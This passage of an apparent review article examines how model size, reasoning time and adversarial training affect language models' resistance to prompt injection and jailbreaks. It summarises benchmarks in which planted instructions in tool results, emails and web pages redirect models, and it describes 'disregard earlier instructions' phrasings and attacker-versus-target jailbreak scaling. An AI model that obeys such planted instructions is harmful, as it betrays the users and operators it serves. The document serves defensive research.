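| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | One example translation | Rose, or dipped slightly and recovered |
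| Llama 2-chat, 7B to 70B | With the attack | Dipped, then recovered |
| T5 and FLAN-T5, up to 3B | No example; out of English | No clear trend |

The fall in the second row may not be entirely due to the attack, because larger Llama 2 models also scored worse on clean questions when given no example. Part of that decline was an artefact, because some models repeated the English question and got credit for it. Sun and Miceli-Barone discount the results for translation out of English for this reason. The Llama curves also have only three points each, so a U shape only means that the 13-billion-parameter model did worst.

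The GPT results are harder to dismiss, because the larger models translated better when they were not under attack. But the decline reversed in the second and third versions of Davinci, which were no larger. This is surprising because Perez and Ribeiro found the second version the easiest to hijack. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, and the example translation may have helped the newer models more than the older ones. Whatever the cause, one attack on one task was not enough to establish whether the second version was more robust than its predecessor.

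The models were also more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when the question was in English. Under attack, they passed the question-mark test 63% of the time when translating from German to English, but 49% from English to German. Sun and Miceli-Barone think this is because the models were trained on far more English, which makes an English question a stronger distraction. That would be inverse scaling with the amount of training data. However, translating out of English also requires writing in a language the model is worse at, which could explain part of the gap.

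### How failure can rise and then fall

These curves are less contradictory than they look. To be hijacked, a model has to be able to act on the injected instruction, and it has to fail to recognise that the instruction ranks below its real task. Both abilities may improve with size, but they push the failure rate in opposite directions. In a simplified form:

failure = chance of acting on the injected instruction if unchecked × (1 − chance of ranking it correctly).

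The numbers below are invented to illustrate this and don't come from any experiment:

| Model | Chance of acting on the instruction if unchecked | Chance of ranking it correctly | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Small | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Tiny and Large fail equally often. Tiny avoids failure because it can hardly follow instructions at all, whereas Large usually recognises which ones to ignore. From Tiny to Small, the ability to follow instructions grows sixfold while the ability to rank them barely improves, so failure rises. From Medium to Large, the ability to follow instructions is already near its maximum, so better ranking makes failure fall.

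A model can also fail the Prize's Prompt Injection task because it can't do the real task. If the four models could copy a sentence correctly 20%, 90%, 99% and 100% of the time when not hijacked, their overall success rates would be 18%, 41%, 33% and 90%. A researcher who tested Tiny, Small and Medium would report an inverted U. Testing only Small and Medium would show inverse scaling, and testing Small, Medium and Large would show a U. The same process can therefore produce all three patterns in the literature, depending on which sizes a researcher has access to.

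The illustration also suggests why instruction tuning hurt robustness in 2022. It made models more likely to act on any instruction but gave them little practice in ranking instructions. Adversarial training targets this ranking directly. In the same 2022 study, Sandoval and colleagues used it to cut goal hijacking of Ada, Babbage and Curie to 0% on their test.

The formula doesn't guarantee a recovery, however. If Large were no better than Medium at ranking, it would fail 69% of the time. The jump from 0.30 to 0.90 is what is in dispute, and experiments on these old models provide little evidence that size alone produces it. Sun and Miceli-Barone cite a coding test in which GPT-4 did worse than smaller OpenAI models. They take this as a sign that scale may not be enough to solve such problems, or may be a very expensive way to do so.

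### Reruns on later models

The closest thing to a modern rerun is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025), which gave nine of the 11 Prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It varied how long each model reasoned before answering. As the models reasoned for longer, their performance mostly stayed flat or improved. All three improved on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved but Sonnet 4 became less accurate. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task on which most of the large models in the original contest had scored close to zero.

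So models from 2025 can do at least some of the tasks that large models failed in 2022. But Gema and colleagues didn't compare model sizes or include the Prompt Injection task, and the 2025 models differ from the older ones in training as well as scale.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of that task on models from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle may be that the metric requires the probabilities behind a model's output, which developers often don't let outsiders see. A modern chat model might also start by pointing out that the sentence contains an instruction, and the test would count this as a failure. The examples have been public for years, so they could be in the models' training data.

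A better test would take several sizes of a current model after pretraining but before instruction tuning, use new examples, and score the text the models generate. This would nearly isolate the effect of size, although pretraining data now includes a lot of writing about prompt injection.

Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of benchmark problems and traced it to how the models were prompted rather than to a lack of ability. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. Even among pairs with a twofold difference in size, the larger model did worse in 239 of 8,214 comparisons (2.9%). Neither result concerns injection, but both suggest that inverse scaling is now an exception that depends on the task and the prompt.

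In *INFUSE*, an October 2026 benchmark of indirect injection, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The larger model was more vulnerable, as in 2022, but OpenAI now trains its models to rank instructions, so the gap could come from differences in that training as well as from size.

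## Comparing sizes within current model families

Developers now usually release models in families, with a small, cheap model and one or more larger ones. Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences between developers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size as well as comparisons of early models did, because many developers now train their models to prioritize some instructions over others, may train each model in a family differently, and seldom publish the details.

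### Measuring the authority of the system prompt

The most careful of these comparisons uses the 41 conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues built from ordinary requirements, such as beginning with "Hello" or "Greetings", or writing in the past or present tense. A short program checks which requirement the answer meets. The researchers ran every pair under four conditions:

- **A:** The system prompt contains one requirement, and the user just asks a question.
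- **B:** The user's message contains the requirement, and there is no system prompt.
- **C:** The system prompt contains one requirement and the user's message contains the other.
- **D:** The user's message contains both.

They also ran each pair in reverse, putting the other requirement in the system prompt. With 50 questions, this makes 41 × 2 × 50 = 4,100 prompts. Condition C has 25 versions of each prompt, because the researchers combined five phrasings of the system prompt with five of the user's message. In one phrasing the user pleads, and in another tells the model to disregard everything earlier. The total is 4,100 × (25 + 3) = 114,800 prompts per model.

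Conditions A and B test ability and produced the compliance rates of at least 94% mentioned earlier. Condition D is needed because a model might follow the system prompt's requirement for reasons unrelated to its source, such as its position in the text. The System Authority Delta, the score given earlier for the Gemma models, subtracts this out:

System Authority Delta = rate at which the system prompt's instruction wins in C − rate at which the same instruction wins in D.

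The first rate comes only from the plainest phrasing. If a model follows an instruction over a competing one 45% of the time when both come from the user, and 80% of the time when that instruction moves to the system prompt, the delta is +0.35. A negative delta means that moving an instruction to the system prompt makes the model less likely to follow it.

| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
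| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |

The Gemma 4 trend is large and can't come from inability, since even the smallest model, E2B, could follow the instructions. (E2B and E4B have roughly 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters.) But the trend rests on three models, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the largest one more heavily on the hierarchy. They point out that E4B mentioned the contradiction in 15.2% of its answers, while the 31-billion-parameter model did so in 4.1% and followed the system prompt more. A still larger Gemma might not score much higher, because a model that follows an instruction half the time when it and the conflicting instruction both come from the user can't score above +0.5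 on this measure.

Llama 3.3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as the Llama 3.1 model, but its delta is only 0.03 higher. Llama 3.3 is also a later release, so the gain may not come from size. When the user's message told the models to disregard earlier instructions, both Llamas followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while Gemma 4 31B still mostly followed it. The system prompt had far more influence on Gemma 4 E4B than on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so differences between families can easily exceed the effect of size within one.

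The smaller Llama seems able to follow the system prompt more often than it does. A simple classifier could predict which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy from its internal activity just before it answered, compared with 80% from knowing only which conflict and phrasings the prompt used. This might only mean that the activity already reflected the model's choice. But altering that activity during generation raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts.

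Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured how strongly each instruction pushed the same Llama model towards the first word of its response. In about a quarter of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, and the system prompt prevailed in only 11% of those cases. When the user's message attributed one instruction to a majority of people and the other to a minority, the majority's instruction prevailed in 72% of the cases where the two pushed in opposite directions. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore favour one source over another, although this one gave more weight to popularity than to the system prompt.

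### Adding tool results

The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues has 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and 1,824 between the user and text planted in a tool result, like the line in the caterer's email. The conflicts cover seven types of requirement, including the answer's format, its accuracy, what the model may disclose and which actions it may take. In some scenarios, the researchers gave the model a ready-made tool result. In others, the model worked as a coding, shopping or health-support agent in a simulator and had to retrieve the planted text itself.

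Each answer passes or fails, and the score gives every type of requirement equal weight. These are the scores for models from the same family, always listed from smaller to larger:

| Models | System over user | User over tool | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, Mini (medium reasoning effort) | 82.3%, 89.6% | 53.6%, 86.8% | 68.0%, 88.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 31B (no reasoning) | 84.4%, 92.3% | 57.8%, 77.7% | 71.1%, 85.0% |
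| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 31B (with reasoning) | 91.2%, 95.6% | 83.8%, 93.0% | 87.5%, 94.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 86.6%, 91.3%, 90.2% | 92.2%, 90.6%, 100.0% | 89.4%, 90.9%, 95.1% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B, Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 71.6%, 60.4% | 16.7%, 5.4% | 44.2%, 32.9% |

The larger model did better in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 comparisons, and the difference was bigger for tool results than for users. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its GPT-5 models, so only their names and prices indicate the order. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's sizes either. Claude's overall score rose with each step up, but Haiku beat Sonnet on tool results.

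For the two Gemma models, "larger" can mean having more parameters in total or using more for each token. The 26B-A4B model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, while the 31B model uses all of its parameters. Without reasoning, their overall scores differ by 14 points. If size explains that gap, the relevant measure is probably the number of parameters in use, since the totals differ by less than a fifth. Different training could also explain the gap.

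The Qwen pair reverses the trend. The larger model has more total parameters and uses more per token, but it followed planted instructions in nearly all the tool scenarios. However, Qwen 3 Next has a newer architecture, so this is partly a comparison of generations.

Inability explains little of this. When McCauley and colleagues ran 365 scenarios with no conflict, the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 models in the table passed at least 98% of them and both Qwen models at least 93%. The agents reached the planted text in 98.3% of the runs that required them to fetch it. In a sample of 10,000 answers that resisted a planted instruction, a judge model rated about 96% as fully or substantially completing the user's task, so models mostly didn't pass by refusing to do anything. Any remaining inability would make the smaller models' disadvantage look smaller than it is.

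The gap between smaller and larger models depends a lot on what the planted text asks for. For requests to change the format or wording of the answer, such as by using limericks or emojis, Gemma 4's score without reasoning rose from 19.0% for the smaller model to 49.2% for the larger. For requests to take an unauthorised action, such as buying something or closing a support ticket, it rose only from 80.0% to 85.5%.

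Warnings also helped the larger Gemma model more than the smaller one. McCauley and colleagues tested models with and without a detailed warning about prompt injection in the system prompt. Without reasoning, the warning raised the smaller model's score on tool results from 52.9% to 66.0% and the larger model's from 63.5% to 91.6%. It made almost no difference to Qwen 3 235B, whose score went from 5.4% to 5.5%.

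### Two studies from early 2025

Earlier studies found weaker or less consistent benefits from size. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from five families on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system prompt asks the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, which includes a request to translate it into Spanish. The researchers ran each task in three ways: with everything in a single user message, with the instructions spread across different sources but in agreement, and with the sources in conflict.

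Larger models scored better on average in all three settings. But in most families, the larger model had a wider gap between its scores under agreement and under conflict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to handle conflicts improves less with scale than the general ability to follow instructions.

This conclusion depends partly on subtracting the scores, because the gap can widen with size even as the model gets better at keeping to its task. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.8% when the instructions agreed and 14.0% when they conflicted, a gap of about 65 points. A hypothetical smaller model that scored 50% and 5% would have a gap of only 45 points, but it would keep only 10% of its score under conflict, compared with 18% for the 70B model.

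Some reversals don't depend on the subtraction. Claude 3 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks under conflict. OpenAI's models improved with size, from 44.3% for GPT-4o mini to 70.0% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy probably explains GPT-4o's lead over other developers' models.

However, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, found GPT-4o slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in English or French, and put the one that should win in the system prompt. The score is the share of answers that satisfied only that requirement. They averaged it over short and long versions of the prompts and three ways of dividing the text between the system prompt and the user:

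| Model | Followed one requirement alone (short prompts) | Followed the system prompt in a conflict (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |

The GPT-4o reversal is caused by one of the three arrangements, in which the system prompt and the user's message both state the whole task, each with its own requirement. GPT-4o followed the system prompt in 31.3% of these cases with short prompts and 26.4% with long ones, compared with 54.2% and 43.0% for GPT-4o mini. Without this arrangement, GPT-4o's average would be 46.8% and GPT-4o mini's 44.4%. The larger Llama also did worse than the smaller one in this arrangement, but better in the other two. Perhaps larger models are more likely to read a repeated task as a revised request, but Geng and colleagues didn't test this.

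When the requirements were labelled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and the user's message said to put the first above the second, Llama 3.1 8B complied 52.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 79.7%. When the only cue to priority was the division between system prompt and user message, the rates were 6.8% and 14.2%. The larger model was much better at applying an explicit ranking, but without one it still rarely treated the system prompt as authoritative.

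Since then, models from other developers have also scored high, with several Claude models and Gemma 4 31B exceeding 90% on McCauley and colleagues' 2026 test. Models may have become more responsive to reminders of the ranking, too. When Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph stating the ranking, Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 14.0% to 17.1% and GPT-4o got worse on some tasks. In the 2026 test, the detailed warning raised the average score on tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. This comparison is only suggestive because the tests and prompts differ.

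The older Llama models remain weak. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in about 10% of conflicts in both Geng and colleagues' study and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' later one. The two studies used different requirements and prompts, so neither result is likely to be a quirk of the test.

### Injections from real web pages

Researchers wrote most of the conflicts above themselves, whereas Khodayari and colleagues used injections from real web pages. Many were instructions to return random numbers or write about an unrelated topic. The researchers chose 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. They then read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the injection.

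| Models | Runs | Obeyed the injection | No usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed (size unpublished) | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Small models were clearly the most susceptible. The difference between medium and large models is much less certain, because one group had 12 successful injections and the other had 14. Chance could produce a gap that small, especially since every model saw the same 100 injections.

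The format of the page affects these rates. Most of the injections were in places a human visitor wouldn't see, such as comments in the page's code. A model that receives the code has evidence that the text was hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes that clue and makes the injection look like an ordinary sentence. Small models followed 8.0% of injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

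Second, the code makes pages much longer, and some models couldn't fit them into their input. These models returned an error instead of a summary, which counted as a failed injection. Errors occurred in 20.3% of runs with the page's code and 25.8% of runs with the full server response, but in 0.7% of runs with plain text. Excluding these runs raises the injection success rates to about 5.0% for small models, 0.7% for medium and 1.3% for large. The order stays the same, so the errors made small models look somewhat safer than they were but didn't create the trend.

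The groups also contain different families. The medium group is mostly recent Qwen 3.5 models, while the large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. A newer medium-sized model could easily resist better than an older large one because of its training. The study is useful for choosing between currently available kinds of model, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer made one model larger and changed nothing else.

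Recognising an injection didn't always protect a model either. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

### Few clean comparisons

A clean comparison would use models from one release, with published sizes and similar training, and would check that each model could do the task. None of these studies fully meets that standard, mainly because developers don't disclose enough about training. Four families, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 4, at least have a shared release and published sizes. The larger models did better on average in all four, but the first three families date from 2024, and the models in Gemma 4, the only recent family, differ in architecture as well as size.

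Most of the reversals, where a larger model was less robust than a smaller one, come from less controlled comparisons. Qwen 3 mixes two designs, the groups of models in the web study mix families, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are unpublished. Another reversal of this kind is *INFUSE*'s finding that GPT-5 was easier to attack than GPT-5-Nano. It doesn't directly contradict McCauley and colleagues' results for Nano and Mini, because they didn't test the full GPT-5. Still, the reversals show that the larger model in a developer's range isn't reliably the more robust one.

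The benefit of size also varies too much between families for size alone to explain it. In Geng and colleagues' test, the Llama models improved by about 6 percentage points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, while Gemma 4's System Authority Delta rose by 0.48 from its smallest model to its largest. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn the instruction hierarchy better when developers train them on it, but greater general ability alone doesn't make them prioritize the system prompt. Testing this would require giving several sizes of one model identical training on the hierarchy, which none of these studies did.

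## Adding compute to training, to reasoning and to the attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) gave many sizes of one model the same defensive training. The models were classifiers that only choose between two labels, so they never had to rank one instruction above another. But the researchers also varied how much compute the attacker used, which lets us ask whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more.

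Their main subject was Pythia, a family of ten open models that all learned from the same 300 billion tokens, so size is almost the only difference between them. The classifier versions ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one of six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
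- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- picking the longer of two words

The attacker adds a short string, usually gibberish, to the end of the input and succeeds if the model's label changes from right to wrong. Inputs the model already got wrong don't count, since treating them as failed attacks would make an inaccurate model look robust. The weakest of the three attacks tries random tokens until the label changes. The strongest uses the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the answer, so it needs access to the model's internals.

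### Size before any defensive training

Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were sometimes more robust. On the film-review task, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better when judging harmlessness but not when detecting spam.

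Luck seems to explain some of this. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the models saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining. Choices like this, which should hardly matter, could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. If the same is true of instruction conflicts, many of the comparisons in the previous section, which rest on two or three models per family, could change if the developers retrained the models.

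### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacked examples with the correct answers. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. They strengthened the attack over the rounds. They trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, which kept the total compute roughly similar.

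On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall, because each round used more. A larger model therefore makes better use of attack examples when they are scarce, as when people have to write them, but a smaller model takes less compute to harden when software can generate attacks easily.

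Developers can't train on every attack they will face, so it also matters how well the training carries over to new ones. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the input and then moved the string:

- **90% of the way through the input:** Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- **At the beginning:** No model reliably resisted, whatever its size.

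Larger models didn't always generalise better, either. Training on random tokens cut small models' failure rate against the strongest attack from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models little. The early report, by contrast, found that only the larger models benefited from this training.

### When both sides double their compute

For models of every size, with or without adversarial training, attackers who spent more compute succeeded more often, and the relationship was smooth. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, the fitted lines have the form

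log₁₀(ρ / (1−ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b.

The slope a determines how much extra compute helps the attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Ten times the compute would raise that to about 9% if a were 1, but only to about 3% if a were 0.5 (both values of a are invented). The slope was often, but not always, lower for larger models.

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attacker compute against defender compute was below 1 at every model size, so when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up with less than double its own. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the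 one used in training.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think the defence might gain the advantage in the long run. Adversarial training worked better on larger models, so a developer who increases model size and adversarial training together might eventually make attacks require more compute than defence. They are extrapolating from models of at most 12 billion parameters, however, and present this outcome as conditional on the trend continuing.

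Some of the larger models' advantage arises because every attempt to find an attack requires running the target, which takes more compute if the target is bigger. Larger Pythia models also withstood more attempts, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes withstood about the same number. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page supplies the compute for the attempts needed to develop it, but the victim supplies the compute to run the model that reads it. For prompt injection, the number of attempts is therefore probably a better guide to robustness than the compute they use.

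Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said in a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that defence still required orders of magnitude more compute than attack. He added that larger models are more valuable targets, which could cancel out their being harder to exploit. But the compute figures for defence and attack aren't directly comparable, because a developer trains the model once and that training helps against every later attack, whereas the study measured the attacker's compute for a single input. Reusable attacks would reduce this advantage for the defender.

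The tasks closest to instruction conflicts are passwords and word length, because their prompts tell the model to ignore anything after a certain point. In these tasks, model size made little difference to how much the strongest attack gained from extra compute. But the added gibberish didn't ask the model to do anything, so a model can resist it without understanding who is speaking. The slopes therefore probably don't carry over to instruction conflicts. The broader pattern, in which size helps more reliably once a model has been trained on attacks, fits the contrast between Gemma 4 and the older Llama models.

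### Giving the model longer to reason

Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on reasoning while it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more of it makes models harder to attack. The researchers varied only the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models, and did no adversarial training for these tasks.

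Several of their tests are real instruction conflicts. In one set, the prompt contains a maths problem and a marked block of text that the model must ignore. The attacker uses the block to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. In another, the model answers a question by reading a web page that contains planted instructions to output a particular word instead. In most of these settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

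The attack success rate didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model lacked the compute to carry out the attacker's request at the lowest levels. The same rise and fall seems to occur as models get larger, for much the same reason.

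They also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. The testers found 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of reasoning. The researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
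| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest, a modest gain against people who can adapt their attacks. With transferred attacks, most of the benefit came by level 3. The top three levels differed by only one or two attacks out of 80.

Extra reasoning didn't help much when the rules were ambiguous. If a request could have a harmless purpose, an automated attacker could usually find a wording that the model would answer. Zaremba and colleagues say that a robust model must be able to separate the parts of its input, have rules for resolving conflicts, have learned those rules, and be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim only that reasoning helps with applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. Separating the parts of the input is a large part of the problem in prompt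 injection.

Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. One attack, designed to make models reason less, worked well on o1-mini but less well on the more capable o1-preview. Developers can at least monitor for suspiciously short reasoning.

### Does this work for other models?

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by making a model answer when it reached its limit and prompting it to continue if it tried to stop early. Each injection test contained a main instruction, data, and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data.

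QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. Most of the other models also improved as the limit rose. Longer reasoning made little difference on requests for harmful content, as with OpenAI's models.

QwQ-32B still followed about a quarter of the planted instructions at the highest limit. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think the gain came mainly from giving models more time to notice and apply this rule. In Geng and colleagues' tests, size helped Llama most when the prompt stated the ranking. More compute, whether from model size or reasoning, may help a model apply a stated rule more than it helps the model infer an unstated one.

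*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles something in the model's training data. Extra reasoning should then add the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust. The experiments found this pattern, and differences in model size didn't explain it. If the proposal is right, adversarial training and reasoning complement each other, so a little training on attacked data would make each extra token of reasoning more useful.

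McCauley and colleagues' 2026 results for Gemma 4 allow a rough check. When the user and a tool result conflicted, reasoning raised the smaller model's score by 26 percentage points and the larger, more robust model's by 15. But it removed 62% of the smaller model's failures and 69% of the larger one's, so whether the more robust model benefited more depends on the measure. By both measures, reasoning helped the models resist planted instructions a lot, in a much newer family than those in the 2025 studies.

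A developer pays for adversarial training once but pays for reasoning on every request, even though nearly all requests are harmless. However, reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so developers often have another reason to pay for it.

### When the reasoning is part of the target

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning, failing a model if malicious text appeared anywhere in it, whatever the final answer. One 14-billion-parameter model passed about 90% of the injection tests with a limit of 100 tokens but fewer than 20% with a limit of 16,000.

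Their explanation uses the same formula as the one for repeated attacks, with tokens in place of attempts. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being malicious (an invented figure), the chance of at least one malicious token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This result is less alarming for prompt injection than it sounds. A model might be counted as failing for repeating a planted instruction while explaining why it should ignore it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an injection attacker usually cares only about the final output. Exposed reasoning matters more if the attacker wants a secret, because the secret leaks as soon as it appears in the reasoning.

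Tool calls are a more serious concern, since a model that can use tools while reasoning might take a harmful action before it has finished thinking. In a simulation, a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning limit was 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when the limit was 8,000. The perfect score may be partly because a model can do little in 100 tokens. The models also had no built-in ability to use tools, so the researchers described the tools in the prompt. The test shows a plausible way for longer reasoning to do harm, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in real agents.

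### Longer reasoning and distraction

Longer reasoning can also give irrelevant text more influence over a model's answer. Gema and colleagues found little evidence of this effect on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so they designed new ones. In one, the model has to work out how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant mathematics or computer code.

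With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When the researchers made it reason for longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and around 80% with the code distractors. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with the mathematical distractors and improved with the code ones. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often tried to find a use for everything in the prompt. This habit could make a model take a planted instruction more seriously, but the study didn't test that because its distractors weren't instructions.

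The researchers also ran the models without specifying how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five mathematical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, Opus 4 and o3-mini were more accurate when asked to reason for longer, but when no length was specified, their longer answers were less accurate.

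Zaremba and colleagues similarly found that, at all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. They think the model was sometimes stuck in an unproductive loop, which an attacker might learn to cause. So raising the effort setting can improve robustness on average even though unusually long reasoning is a warning sign.

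### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can use better models as well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used up to four methods to seek answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try worked, using the best method for each pair.

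They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets were harder to break. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1−p)) and the gap is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's.

Take an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, and a target that scores 82%. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.52, so the gap is −1.03. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.57, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 7%. Other pairings give very different results:

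| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 82% | 7% |
| 82% | 82% | 31% |
| 82% | 62% | 73% |

If a developer upgrades its model from 62% to 82% and the attacker stays the same, the attack success rate falls from 31% to 7%. If the attacker upgrades too, the rate returns to 31%. If only the attacker upgrades, it rises to 73%. On this curve, better models protect their users only while they are more capable than the models attackers can get.

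However, Panfilov and colleagues treat the exam score as a stand-in for safety training, which they assume is what protects a target but which developers rarely describe in enough detail to measure. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the curve doesn't show that capability itself protects them. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training, and later Llama releases lost this advantage. The researchers left the four early models out of the typical curve.

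These percentages may not carry over to prompt injection. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks dangerous, but a planted instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email. The attacking models in the study could also see the target's replies and try again, while someone who plants text in a web page may never learn how the victim's model responded. Models with better exam scores might not be more robust at first, because weak models are partly protected by being unable to finish the attacker's task. The curve's dependence on relative capability seems more likely to carry over than its numbers, because an attacker can use a stronger model to write injections just as easily as jailbreaks.

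## Comparing successive releases on fixed attacks

Developers who say that a new release is more robust than the last usually base the claim on tests with fixed attacks. They may have trained the new release against those attacks, so rising scores are weaker evidence of robustness to new attacks than to old ones.

### OpenAI's retired tests

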